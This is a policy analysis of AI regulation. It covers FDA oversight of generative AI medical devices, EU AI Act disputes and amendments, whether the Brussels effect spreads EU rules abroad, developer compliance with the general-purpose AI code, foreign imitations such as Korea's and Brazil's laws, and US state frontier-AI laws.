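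Software changes more often than a hip implant, and manufacturers normally need a new FDA review for a significant change. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For instance, a firm could get advance permission to retrain its lung-scan software on images from a new scanner, as long as the new version passed the agreed tests. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025, which IntuitionLabs describes as a shift towards overseeing a device throughout its life.

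Such plans could work for routine updates to a general-purpose model. They would work less well for a new version with abilities its developer had not expected, because the developer could not have listed those changes in advance.

As of September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that used generative AI. Whether a product is a medical device depends largely on the use its maker intends, so a general chatbot can stay outside device law even though people ask it about their symptoms. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which it thinks may bring risks that older medical software does not. According to FDA (2026), the head of its device centre hoped that the resulting approach would become a "potential model for regulators around the world". By November patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How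 should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. An FDA pilot also appears to let some generative AI devices reach patients before their makers have proved them safe, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026). So even an experienced regulator with strong powers has not settled how to judge generative AI, the kind of AI that general-purpose models use.

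### Common methods and uneven evidence

Regulators agree more easily on how developers should work. In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of national authorities, published principles of good machine learning practice. Under these principles, developers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep test data separate from training data, test the doctor and the software together under realistic conditions, and monitor the device once it is in use. The principles would suit most AI products. They set no minimum accuracy for devices, and each regulator still decides whether to authorise a device.

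Comparisons of American and European AI devices are older and incomplete. Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found 222 AI devices authorised in the United States and 240 in Europe between 2015 and 2020. Of the 124 available in both places, 80 had reached Europe first. This fits the wider history of devices, since most of that period came before Europe's stricter device law took effect. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), in *European Radiology*, examined 100 radiology AI products sold in Europe and found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64. Evidence seems to have been thin in both markets, but the European figure is based on journals and the American review on regulatory documents, so comparing them cannot establish which market had better evidence.

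### Europe's dispute over two laws

The AI Act lists existing product-safety laws in two groups, Section A and Section B. Products covered by Section A laws must meet both those laws and the Act's high-risk requirements. Products covered by Section B laws are exempt from most of the Act, though lawmakers are supposed to add similar requirements to those laws over time. Medical devices began in Section A. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to Section B, as part of its plan to simplify device law.

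Manufacturers wanted one set of rules and one assessment. The proposal would not necessarily have weakened protection, because the Commission would have had to consider the AI Act's requirements when it updated device law. In *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, Hogan Lovells expected significant parts of the Act to return through those updates, though nobody could know how much until the Commission wrote them.

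The Parliament and national governments rejected the move on 7 May 2026, when they agreed on separate amendments to the AI Act. MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had won an exemption after sustained German pressure, while medical devices had not. As a compromise, the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. Notified bodies that assess devices can apply once for permission to work under both laws, and under certain conditions they can assess high-risk AI for 18 months before getting it. This should reduce the risk of a shortage like the one that followed the 2017 device law.

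The dispute is not over, because the plan to simplify device law is still before the Parliament. In September, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this second law might take devices out of the AI Act. On 3 December, the day the Parliament's public health committee voted on the plan, TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the fake hip and PIP cases show why weak checks are dangerous.

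Devices could also escape the high-risk duties while remaining in Section A. The AI Act treats AI in a device as high-risk only if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Commission's plan would generally put software for diagnosis or treatment in the lowest risk class, whose manufacturers usually assess their own products. Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* argues that the exceptions are so broad that hardly any software would fall into that class. If that is wrong, the change to device law alone would reduce how many devices face the AI Act's high-risk duties.

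### Shared principles for AI in drug development

On 14 January 2026 the EMA and the FDA published ten principles for companies that use AI to discover, test, manufacture or monitor medicines. They began their discussions with the machine learning principles for devices, according to White & Case's *New bilateral AI collaboration between the EMA and FDA*. Under the principles, companies should use AI for a well-defined purpose, record where their data came from and how they processed them, and explain the system's limits in plain language. Data scientists should work with clinical staff, and companies should keep checking whether performance declines as the data change.

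The principles are not binding. They contain no pass marks or penalties, and neither agency promises to accept the other's view of an AI tool. *EU and US Regulators Reach Landmark Accord on AI Principles* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that, according to the European drug industry's association, the principles do not fundamentally change how its members already use AI. The agencies agreed on good practice before they had finished a shared glossary of AI terms. ICH cannot force its members to apply its guidelines either, but those guidelines are specific enough for companies to follow the same procedure in several countries.

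### Which findings transfer?

The medical findings most likely to apply to AI are those that depend on the incentives of firms and regulators, because those incentives are similar in both fields. Findings that depend on the properties of a drug or implant are less useful.

| Medical finding | How well it transfers to general-purpose AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Work moves to places with quicker or lighter rules | Strongly | A developer can gain from moving work abroad and still sell at home |
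| Assessors paid by manufacturers may compete on leniency | Strongly | AI developers have the same reason to prefer an easy assessor |
| Regulators agree on methods before they agree on decisions | Strongly | They already have common principles for AI devices and drug development |
| A large market can keep strict rules when others are lax | Weakly | It can bind sellers, but its people can still suffer from models used elsewhere |
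| Tests required by one country help users in others | Weakly | Developers sell the same models widely, but each new version makes old results less useful |
| Harm at home leads to stricter law | Weakly | Victims may live far from the developer, and the cause may be hard to trace |
| Regulators can weigh benefit and harm for one approved use | Not at all, except for AI products with a narrow purpose | A general-purpose model has too many uses |

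The size of the medical effects does not carry over to AI either. Hwang and colleagues estimated the extra risk from devices approved first in Europe by studying products whose faults doctors could find and report. Nobody has a comparable count of failures for general-purpose models released under strict and lax laws.

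## Do companies apply the strictest AI law worldwide?

Under the de facto Brussels effect, a developer that must follow European rules in Paris also follows them in São Paulo or Chicago, although no law there requires it. The developer could instead keep a separate version for Europe or stay out of Europe.

### One version, two versions or none

Suppose a developer earns 30 a year from selling in the strict market and spends 8 to comply there. Using the strict version elsewhere loses another 4, because the safeguards cost money to run or put off some customers. Keeping a second, laxer version for other markets costs v.

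With one worldwide version, the strict market adds 30 − 8 − 4 = 18 to the developer's profit. With two versions, it adds 30 − 8 − v = 22 − v. The developer therefore uses one version if v is more than 4 and two versions if v is less than 4. It leaves the strict market if the total cost, 8 plus the smaller of 4 and v, exceeds 30.

With these numbers, the developer would stay in the strict market by a wide margin. That could change if compliance cost 27 instead of 8. If a second version cost only 1, the developer would still split and stay, with a profit of 2. If a second version cost 5, the cheapest way to stay would be a single version at a total cost of 31, which is more than the strict market is worth to the developer, so it would leave. A low cost of making a second version therefore keeps products on sale in the strict market, but it also stops the strict rule from spreading.

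The loss of 4 may also turn into a gain. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat Europe's CE mark as a sign of quality. If foreign customers see compliance with the AI Act the same way, a developer will sell the strict version everywhere, even if a second version would cost little.

The cost of keeping two versions, v, depends mostly on how early in development they have to diverge. Tesla met a European rule on driver assistance with a software update that limited Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A rule about training data is harder to confine to one region, because a second version may need a second training run. Identifying which customers are in Europe adds little to the cost, since a company can usually check an internet address or offer the European version only in European app stores.

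### The predictions of 2022

In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung used this reasoning to predict which parts of the AI Act companies would apply abroad. They based their predictions on the European Commission's 2021 draft, in which most of the detailed duties applied to high-risk systems.

| Requirement | Would companies apply it worldwide? | Main reason | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management and monitoring after sale | Plausibly | Much of the cost comes from setting up the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
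| Technical documentation | Reasonably likely | Once written, it is cheap to share | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reasonably likely | Improvements go into the underlying model | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Quality of training data | Likely, unless the law requires local data | The versions would part early | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Only if customers elsewhere value it | A notice is cheap to add, and cheap to add only in Europe | August 2026 |
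| Bans | Mostly unlikely | Companies can simply not sell the product in Europe | February 2025 for most |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Likely for some, if the law covered them | Compliance might require changes in training | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |

Companies have less reason to extend human oversight worldwide, because they may have to hire more staff to do it. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to be more likely to apply the strictest rules worldwide to medical devices, which manufacturers tend to design once for the world market, than to credit scoring, where companies already adapt to national rules.

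They did not expect many companies to abandon Europe. The Commission had estimated that the draft would add at most 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure at up to 17%. Costs of that size could discourage a small firm but would rarely outweigh a large company's European sales.

Privacy law offers a precedent whose effect has been measured. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people the rights to have their data erased and to take it to another service. A Princeton thesis cited by Siegmann and Anderljung found that 58% of popular websites offered both rights to Americans, whom the law did not protect, which is a substantial but incomplete effect abroad.

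Most of the AI predictions cannot be tested yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. Governments gave final approval to the delay on 29 June 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). Until the rules apply in Europe, a company that makes hiring software has little reason to rebuild it for the rest of the world. The duties on general-purpose models are already in force, so they provide better evidence.

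### Duties that attach to the model

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce their risks and secure them. These duties apply to the model itself. If a developer finds that a model can help someone make a pathogen and retrains it to refuse, users in Brazil get the safer model too. The developer could instead use a filter that runs only for European accounts, but this would save little, and the developer would have to explain to everyone else why they had less protection.

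The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the clearest record of which developers have accepted these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover duties that all providers of such models have. The third, on safety and security, is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

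Kroet (2025) reported that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had 26 signatories just before the duties took effect. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission gives no reason there for the lower number. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

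Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other big Chinese developers are not on the list of signatories either. Any of these companies that offers a model in Europe is still subject to the Act.

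Most of the leading American developers signed the code, which shows that they chose to stay in Europe and comply in the way the Commission preferred. Their signatures are not evidence that the code changed what they do elsewhere, because signatories promise to follow it only for models they offer in the EU.

It is also hard to tell how much the EU code has shaped developers' published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work matches the code. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023 and Google followed in 2024, all before the code existed. The Commission describes the code's safety chapter as a set of "state-of-the-art practices",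 which suggests that its drafters borrowed from what developers already did. The code may still have made it harder for signatories to abandon those practices. California's SB 53 now pushes large developers in the same direction, so what they do next can't be attributed to the EU alone.

### How well do developers comply in Europe?

A rule is unlikely to protect people abroad if companies ignore it where it applies. Every provider of general-purpose models must publish a summary of its training data, and outsiders can easily check whether it has done so. Anyone in the world can read the summary, so the effect of this duty should reach other countries at no extra cost.

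Some AI companies did little to comply with a transparency rule before it could be enforced. Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* reports that some had published only a paragraph or two about their training data, even though the duty to disclose it had already taken effect. It suggests they were using the year before enforcement to reveal as little as possible, and questions whether some signatories meant to keep their promises.

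Enforcement seems to have helped. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for summaries when the AI Office gained its powers in August 2026 and found that many more providers had published one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It found 39 summaries and judged that 20 models still lacked one. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. That omission may be lawful if one model is built on the other.

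AIAL graded the summaries poorly, mostly giving them a C for transparency and between a C-minus and a D for usefulness. No provider listed the websites it had collected data from, although the official template calls for them. Google used one document for a whole family of models, whereas Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones, which often showed important differences between models. Among Chinese developers, AIAL found a summary only from MiniMax.

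AIAL applied its own reading of the law, and the AI Office may accept less. But the Office has begun to ask model providers for more information, and sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

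Such inquiries could affect products outside Europe even if no other country copies the rule. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that a company that finds a fault through European checks may feel obliged to fix it everywhere, because an American court might hold that it knew about the danger if it left the fault in its American product. They add that the same fear could instead lead some companies to set up separate products and separate risk teams, so that a discovery in Europe would reveal less about what they sell in America.

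### Duties that attach to a local use

Other rules apply to what a particular user sees or does, such as the AI Act's duties to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to label AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed a separate voluntary code on these duties by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). That is many more than signed the code for general-purpose models, but far more organisations run chatbots or publish AI-generated images than train large models.

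A company can show the chatbot notice to a user in Lyon and hide it from a user in Boston. In the example, v is close to zero, so the company will show the notice only in the EU unless showing it elsewhere costs almost nothing or customers there want it. The machine-readable marks that the Act requires in AI-generated images may spread more easily, because people send images across borders and a company may find it simpler to mark them all.

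Companies can also withhold a whole feature from some regions. In June 2026 Apple announced that its redesigned assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU for the time being. Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. It claimed that EU regulators had rejected every proposal it made for launching the feature under that law, and it gave no launch date (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Brussels blamed Apple for the delay (ABC News, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

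Apple is withholding Siri AI in mainland China as well as the EU, citing regulatory requirements in both, according to TechNode's *Apple delays AI-powered Siri in EU and China over regulatory hurdles* (2026). It still sells phones in both places, so it has split its product rather than left either market. This fits Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction that much of the Digital Markets Act would have little effect abroad, because companies could cheaply behave differently in Europe and had a lot to gain from doing so.

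Meta gave a broader reason in July 2024, when it said it would withhold from the EU a model that handled both images and text. It blamed the "unpredictable" regulatory environment, while it was in dispute with European authorities over whether data protection law let it train models on users' posts. Neither company blamed the AI Act, so these cases are poor evidence about the effects of AI safety rules. They do show that a large company will offer Europeans less rather than change a product worldwide, at least when it can switch off the disputed part.

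*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services. It predicts that the AI Act will have more effect outside the EU, partly because running separate AI governance systems for each market may be too complex and risky. That reasoning is plausible for a company's internal procedures, but less so for on-screen notices.

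### What 2,973 companies disclosed

In July 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news company, published an analysis of what 2,973 companies disclose about AI. Only a small group of them cited the AI Act, and 47% of that group had their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation described this as a Brussels effect that was "not yet broad-based".

| Group | Share of the group above | Approximate number | Share of the sample |
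|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | | 2,973 | 100% |
| Report following a formal AI governance framework | 13% | 386 | 13% |
| Cite the AI Act as that framework | 53% | 205 | 7% |
| Have their headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 | 3% |

About 96 companies outside the EU therefore cited the Act. American firms made up 35% of them, or about 34 companies.

Most of the sample also came from outside the EU. The foundation's earlier report with UNESCO used almost the same companies and counted 676 in Europe, excluding Britain. Some of those are Swiss or Norwegian, so the sample had at most 676 EU companies. A company's location still made a big difference, as at least 16% of the EU companies cited the Act, compared with about 4% of the others.

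These figures measure what companies say publicly, which may differ from what they do. *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) found that 13% of companies publicly claim to follow a formal framework. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, makes the stronger claim that 13% have one. For the 2026 report, a language model read the companies' reports and websites and recorded only explicit statements, and analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample. The count therefore misses companies that follow the Act without mentioning it and includes any that mention it in an annual report but do nothing.

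The same data suggest that practice lags behind such statements. Only 12.4% of all the companies reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems. Even among those most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Non-EU companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on having an AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. This may only mean that non-EU companies that cite the Act already take AI governance seriously.

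Many of the 96 companies may also have been legally required to follow the Act. It binds foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there, although the article's introduction describes the 96 as having no legal obligation to follow it. The published percentages classify companies by where they are headquartered, not where they do business, so they don't show which companies must comply and which choose to.

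Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes two Brussels effects. The first is legal, where EU law applies to a foreign company because of what it does in Europe. The second is driven by market forces, which lead a company to extend the EU rule to its operations elsewhere, and Greenleaf gives Anthropic as an example. Only the second gives people outside Europe protections that their own law does not. To measure it, researchers would have to compare the same product inside and outside Europe, as the privacy study did when it checked what websites offered Americans.

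## Are governments copying strict AI laws or weakening their own?

A company that chooses to follow EU rules worldwide gives people outside Europe protection that it can later withdraw. A law of their own would be more secure, and it would also bind firms that sell nothing in Europe. Some governments have passed such laws by copying the EU's. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) gives the privacy laws of California and Brazil as examples, both inspired by Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act has had fewer imitators, and the EU has since postponed and trimmed parts of it.

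### Foreign versions of the AI Act

Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting laws similar to the AI Act, while Peru already had two that resembled it. Norway was adopting the Act into its own law. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches. Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed laws with some European features at the end of 2025.

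| Country | What resembles the AI Act | Main differences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Extra duties for "high-impact" AI | No banned uses or compulsory outside audits; very low fines | In force since January 2026; government plans amendments |
| Brazil | Risk levels, bans, similar high-risk sectors | A chapter of individual rights; payment for copyrighted training material; lower fines | Passed the Senate in December 2024; still in the Chamber of Deputies in November 2026 |
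| Canada | Duties for "high-impact" systems | Left much of the detail to later regulations | Bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| Peru | Banned and high-risk uses | Weak oversight, according to analysts Bologa cites | Law passed in 2023; detailed rules issued in 2025 |
| Vietnam | Duties graded by risk | Also sets up a state fund for AI | In force since March 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | Duties graded by risk, some bans | Also sets up a state platform for AI developers | In force since January 2026 |

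South Korea's AI law borrows heavily from Europe's but is less strict. According to Bologa, developers of high-impact systems must file a risk review with the science ministry, but outside certification is optional. The maximum fine is ₩30 million, about €21,000. For a company with €50 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is roughly 70,000 times as much.

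The Korean government also chose to focus on guidance rather than punishment in the law's first year (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). Companies still have trouble telling whether the law covers them. At a seminar in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The bank could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so need not tell applicants that a machine assessed them. Kang wanted lawmakers to rule out that interpretation (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

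Korea's amendments have so far done more to promote AI than to change how strictly the law regulates it. Since July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when making purchases, and the state has given more help to people who struggle to use AI (Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026)). In November a national committee decided to revise the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence and security, which the Act does not cover (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

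Brazil's bill follows the EU more closely. It bans social scoring and subliminal manipulation, puts heavier duties on AI in much the same sectors, and covers foreign systems that have effects in Brazil. The law firm Barbieri Advogados' comparison, *Brazil’s AI Act*, traces several provisions directly to the European text. It also describes how senators softened the bill by leaving credit scoring out of the high-risk group and, after industry lobbying, weakening protections for workers. The largest fine would be R$50 million or 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue, whereas the EU uses worldwide revenue.

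The bill is stricter than the AI Act in two respects. It gives people rights they could enforce themselves, including a right to have a human make decisions that significantly affect them. It would also make developers pay for copyrighted works they use to train commercial AI. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* describes the payment requirement as stricter than the rules in the EU, Japan or the United States, and reports the technology industry's warning that companies would train their models abroad.

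The Brazilian Senate approved the bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies has not voted on it. The Chamber's president set a vote for 27 May 2026 and then let the date pass. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar. The Senate's version also raised a constitutional problem because it gave the data protection authority new powers, a change only the executive may propose. By July the Chamber had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

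In early December the deputies passed a bill on competition in digital markets, which the Chamber's president welcomed in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*, so they do not oppose all digital regulation. Even if they pass the AI bill soon, enforcement could take years. Brazil enacted its privacy law in 2018, and the authority enforcing it imposed its first notable penalty in 2023. Barbieri Advogados estimate that at that pace, serious AI enforcement might not begin until 2030 or later.

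### Why the privacy law spread further

Governments could benefit from copying the GDPR. If the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does, companies can move such data there freely. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* cites a study in which countries with this status increased their digital trade by up to 14%. The AI Act offers no comparable reward. A Brazilian company that sells AI in Europe must follow the Act whatever Brazil's own law requires, so copying the Act into Brazilian law would not get the company's product into Europe any sooner.

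ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, thinks poorer countries should avoid copying the EU. It argues that Kenya and others took on expensive privacy rules without getting the free flow of data. Some of its evidence is weak, because it links Indonesian and South African data restrictions to lower output between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR took effect only in 2018. Its point about regulators' capacity is more convincing, since a small regulator may be unable to check whether a company has tested a complex model properly.

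Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, makes a similar point about capacity and adds that some governments may choose not to follow the EU because they want more control over their own technology. Companies may not press them to follow it either. A company that can cheaply offer Europe a separate version has little reason to ask for European rules at home, unlike the car exporters behind the California effect. Bologa adds that the Act is hard to copy because it combines product audits, rights assessments and voluntary codes, and that it makes companies pay for much of their compliance before they sell anything.

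Copying the Act would not necessarily raise standards everywhere. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) argues that the Act will probably spread, but would take its weaknesses with it. The Act treats discrimination and other violations of rights much like product defects, as risks that a manufacturer can measure and reduce. Some harms to rights are hard to measure, and others build up from many acts that each look minor. Brazil's senators seem to have noticed this gap, since they added a chapter on individual rights. Their bill is some evidence that copying the Act would not spread its faults unchanged.

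Crum expects governments to try different rules, watch the results and copy what works, instead of following a single leader. The EU would copy others as well as being copied. The AI Act fits this account in one respect, because its definition of an AI system draws on the OECD's. Greenleaf describes two routes for European influence, the Act's legal reach over foreign sellers and the pull of the EU market. Neither requires other governments to copy the Act, so a count of foreign copies understates Europe's influence. The count is still a fair test of the prediction that the Act would become the world's model, and so far the evidence is against that prediction.

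### California, New York and Illinois

American states have copied one another more readily. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Its threshold is 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

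New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same revenue threshold as California's law and also requires developers to publish frameworks, but it sets a stricter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million. The legislature had approved $10 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the lower figure, which is closer to California's, before signing the bill in December 2025.

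Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two laws and also takes effect in January 2027, but it goes further on audits. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. California's law requires developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any.

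In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly audits by outside firms. OpenAI warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. Illinois adopted the audit requirement two years later.

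This looks more like a race to the top than a race to the bottom, though Illinois and New York had less business to lose by being strict than California did. Most companies that train frontier models are based in California, so an audit rule in Illinois mainly imposes costs on firms elsewhere. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales, and far less for the largest developers.

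### What the EU changed in July 2026

The EU published Regulation 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. It mainly postponed those rules to December 2027 or August 2028, which also leaves more systems permanently outside them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), if a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting those duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

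The regulation also narrowed several duties. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. The Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, but the Commission must write them into machinery law by August 2028, so this change may only move the requirements to another law.

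Companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover now get some of the relief previously reserved for smaller firms, including a lower limit on fines. Their maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules used to be €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever was higher. It is now whichever is lower, so the maximum for a company with €100 million in turnover has fallen from €15 million to €3 million.

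But the same regulation added two bans from 2 December 2026, on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A developer can break either ban without intending such use if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation also gave the AI Office clearer powers to inspect companies on site, and sole authority over most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model.

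The Parliament and the governments resisted some of the Commission's proposals to loosen the Act. The Commission had proposed ending companies' duty to train staff in AI, but the Parliament kept a weaker version. The Commission would have let companies process sensitive personal data when "necessary" to correct bias, but both the Parliament and the governments insisted on "strictly necessary". They also wrote fixed start dates for the high-risk rules into the law, instead of letting the start depend on a later Commission decision. On product law, however, the Parliament wanted more relief than the final text gave. It would have moved every type of product out of the group to which the Act applies directly, while the final text moved only machinery.

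### Pressure from Washington

The United States had no federal AI law to weaken, so the Trump administration and its allies in Congress targeted state laws instead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so he still needed Congress to override them.

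In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a four-page framework calling for a federal standard that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens". States would remain in charge of children's safety, the location of data centres and their own purchases of AI. *Becoming Ungovernable*, a newsletter from AI Central, reports that the administration justified this partly by arguing that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China. Trade groups representing the largest developers welcomed the plan.

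By December 2026 the state laws were still in place, and the plan's prospects had worsened. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. A bill that cancels state laws without replacing them now looks unlikely to pass.

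Colorado weakened its AI law on its own. In 2024 it passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Almada reports that American lawyers saw the law as influenced by the EU. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said he was worried about its effect on the industry and would prefer a federal rule. In 2025 lawmakers could not agree on a rewrite and postponed the law from February to June 2026. They then replaced it with a narrower one. Colorado had followed Europe more closely than any other state but gave up much of what it had copied, while the states that wrote their own rules for frontier developers kept them.

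Britain's Labour government promised a law on the most powerful AI models in July 2024, but Parliament has still not passed a bill. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration, and were concerned that regulation might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The same month, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris.

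### Are these changes a race?

Governments may weaken their rules at about the same time for unrelated reasons. The order of events and the reasons governments give help show whether they are racing.

| Change | Had a rival loosened first? | Was competition a stated motive? | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU amendments | Yes, but Europe's campaign for simpler rules began earlier | Yes | Technical standards were not ready |
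| Federal action against state laws | Not China, the rival it named | Yes | Companies wanted one national rule |
| Colorado's retreat | No clear case | Yes, among the governor's concerns | Lawmakers disagreed over how to make the law workable |
| Britain's delay | Yes, the United States | Yes, according to *The Guardian* | The government wanted good relations with Washington |

Competition was a motive in all four cases, but only Britain's delay clearly followed a rival's loosening. Trump cancelled President Biden's AI order in January 2025, and a month later British ministers were reportedly waiting for Washington. The link is less clear in Europe. The Commission proposed its amendments in November 2025, after the American change, but AI Central traces the political push to reports on Europe's economy by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta and to a declaration by European leaders in November 2024,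 before Trump returned to office. European leaders were already worried about growth and competitiveness when the American change gave them a further reason to worry.

American officials usually justify looser AI rules by pointing to China, but China has been adding binding rules. They may believe that Chinese companies face fewer obstacles in developing models, which could be true on some subjects. Still, the United States is not matching Chinese laxness if it relaxes its rules while China tightens some of its own. The argument about China may appeal to people who would want lighter rules anyway.

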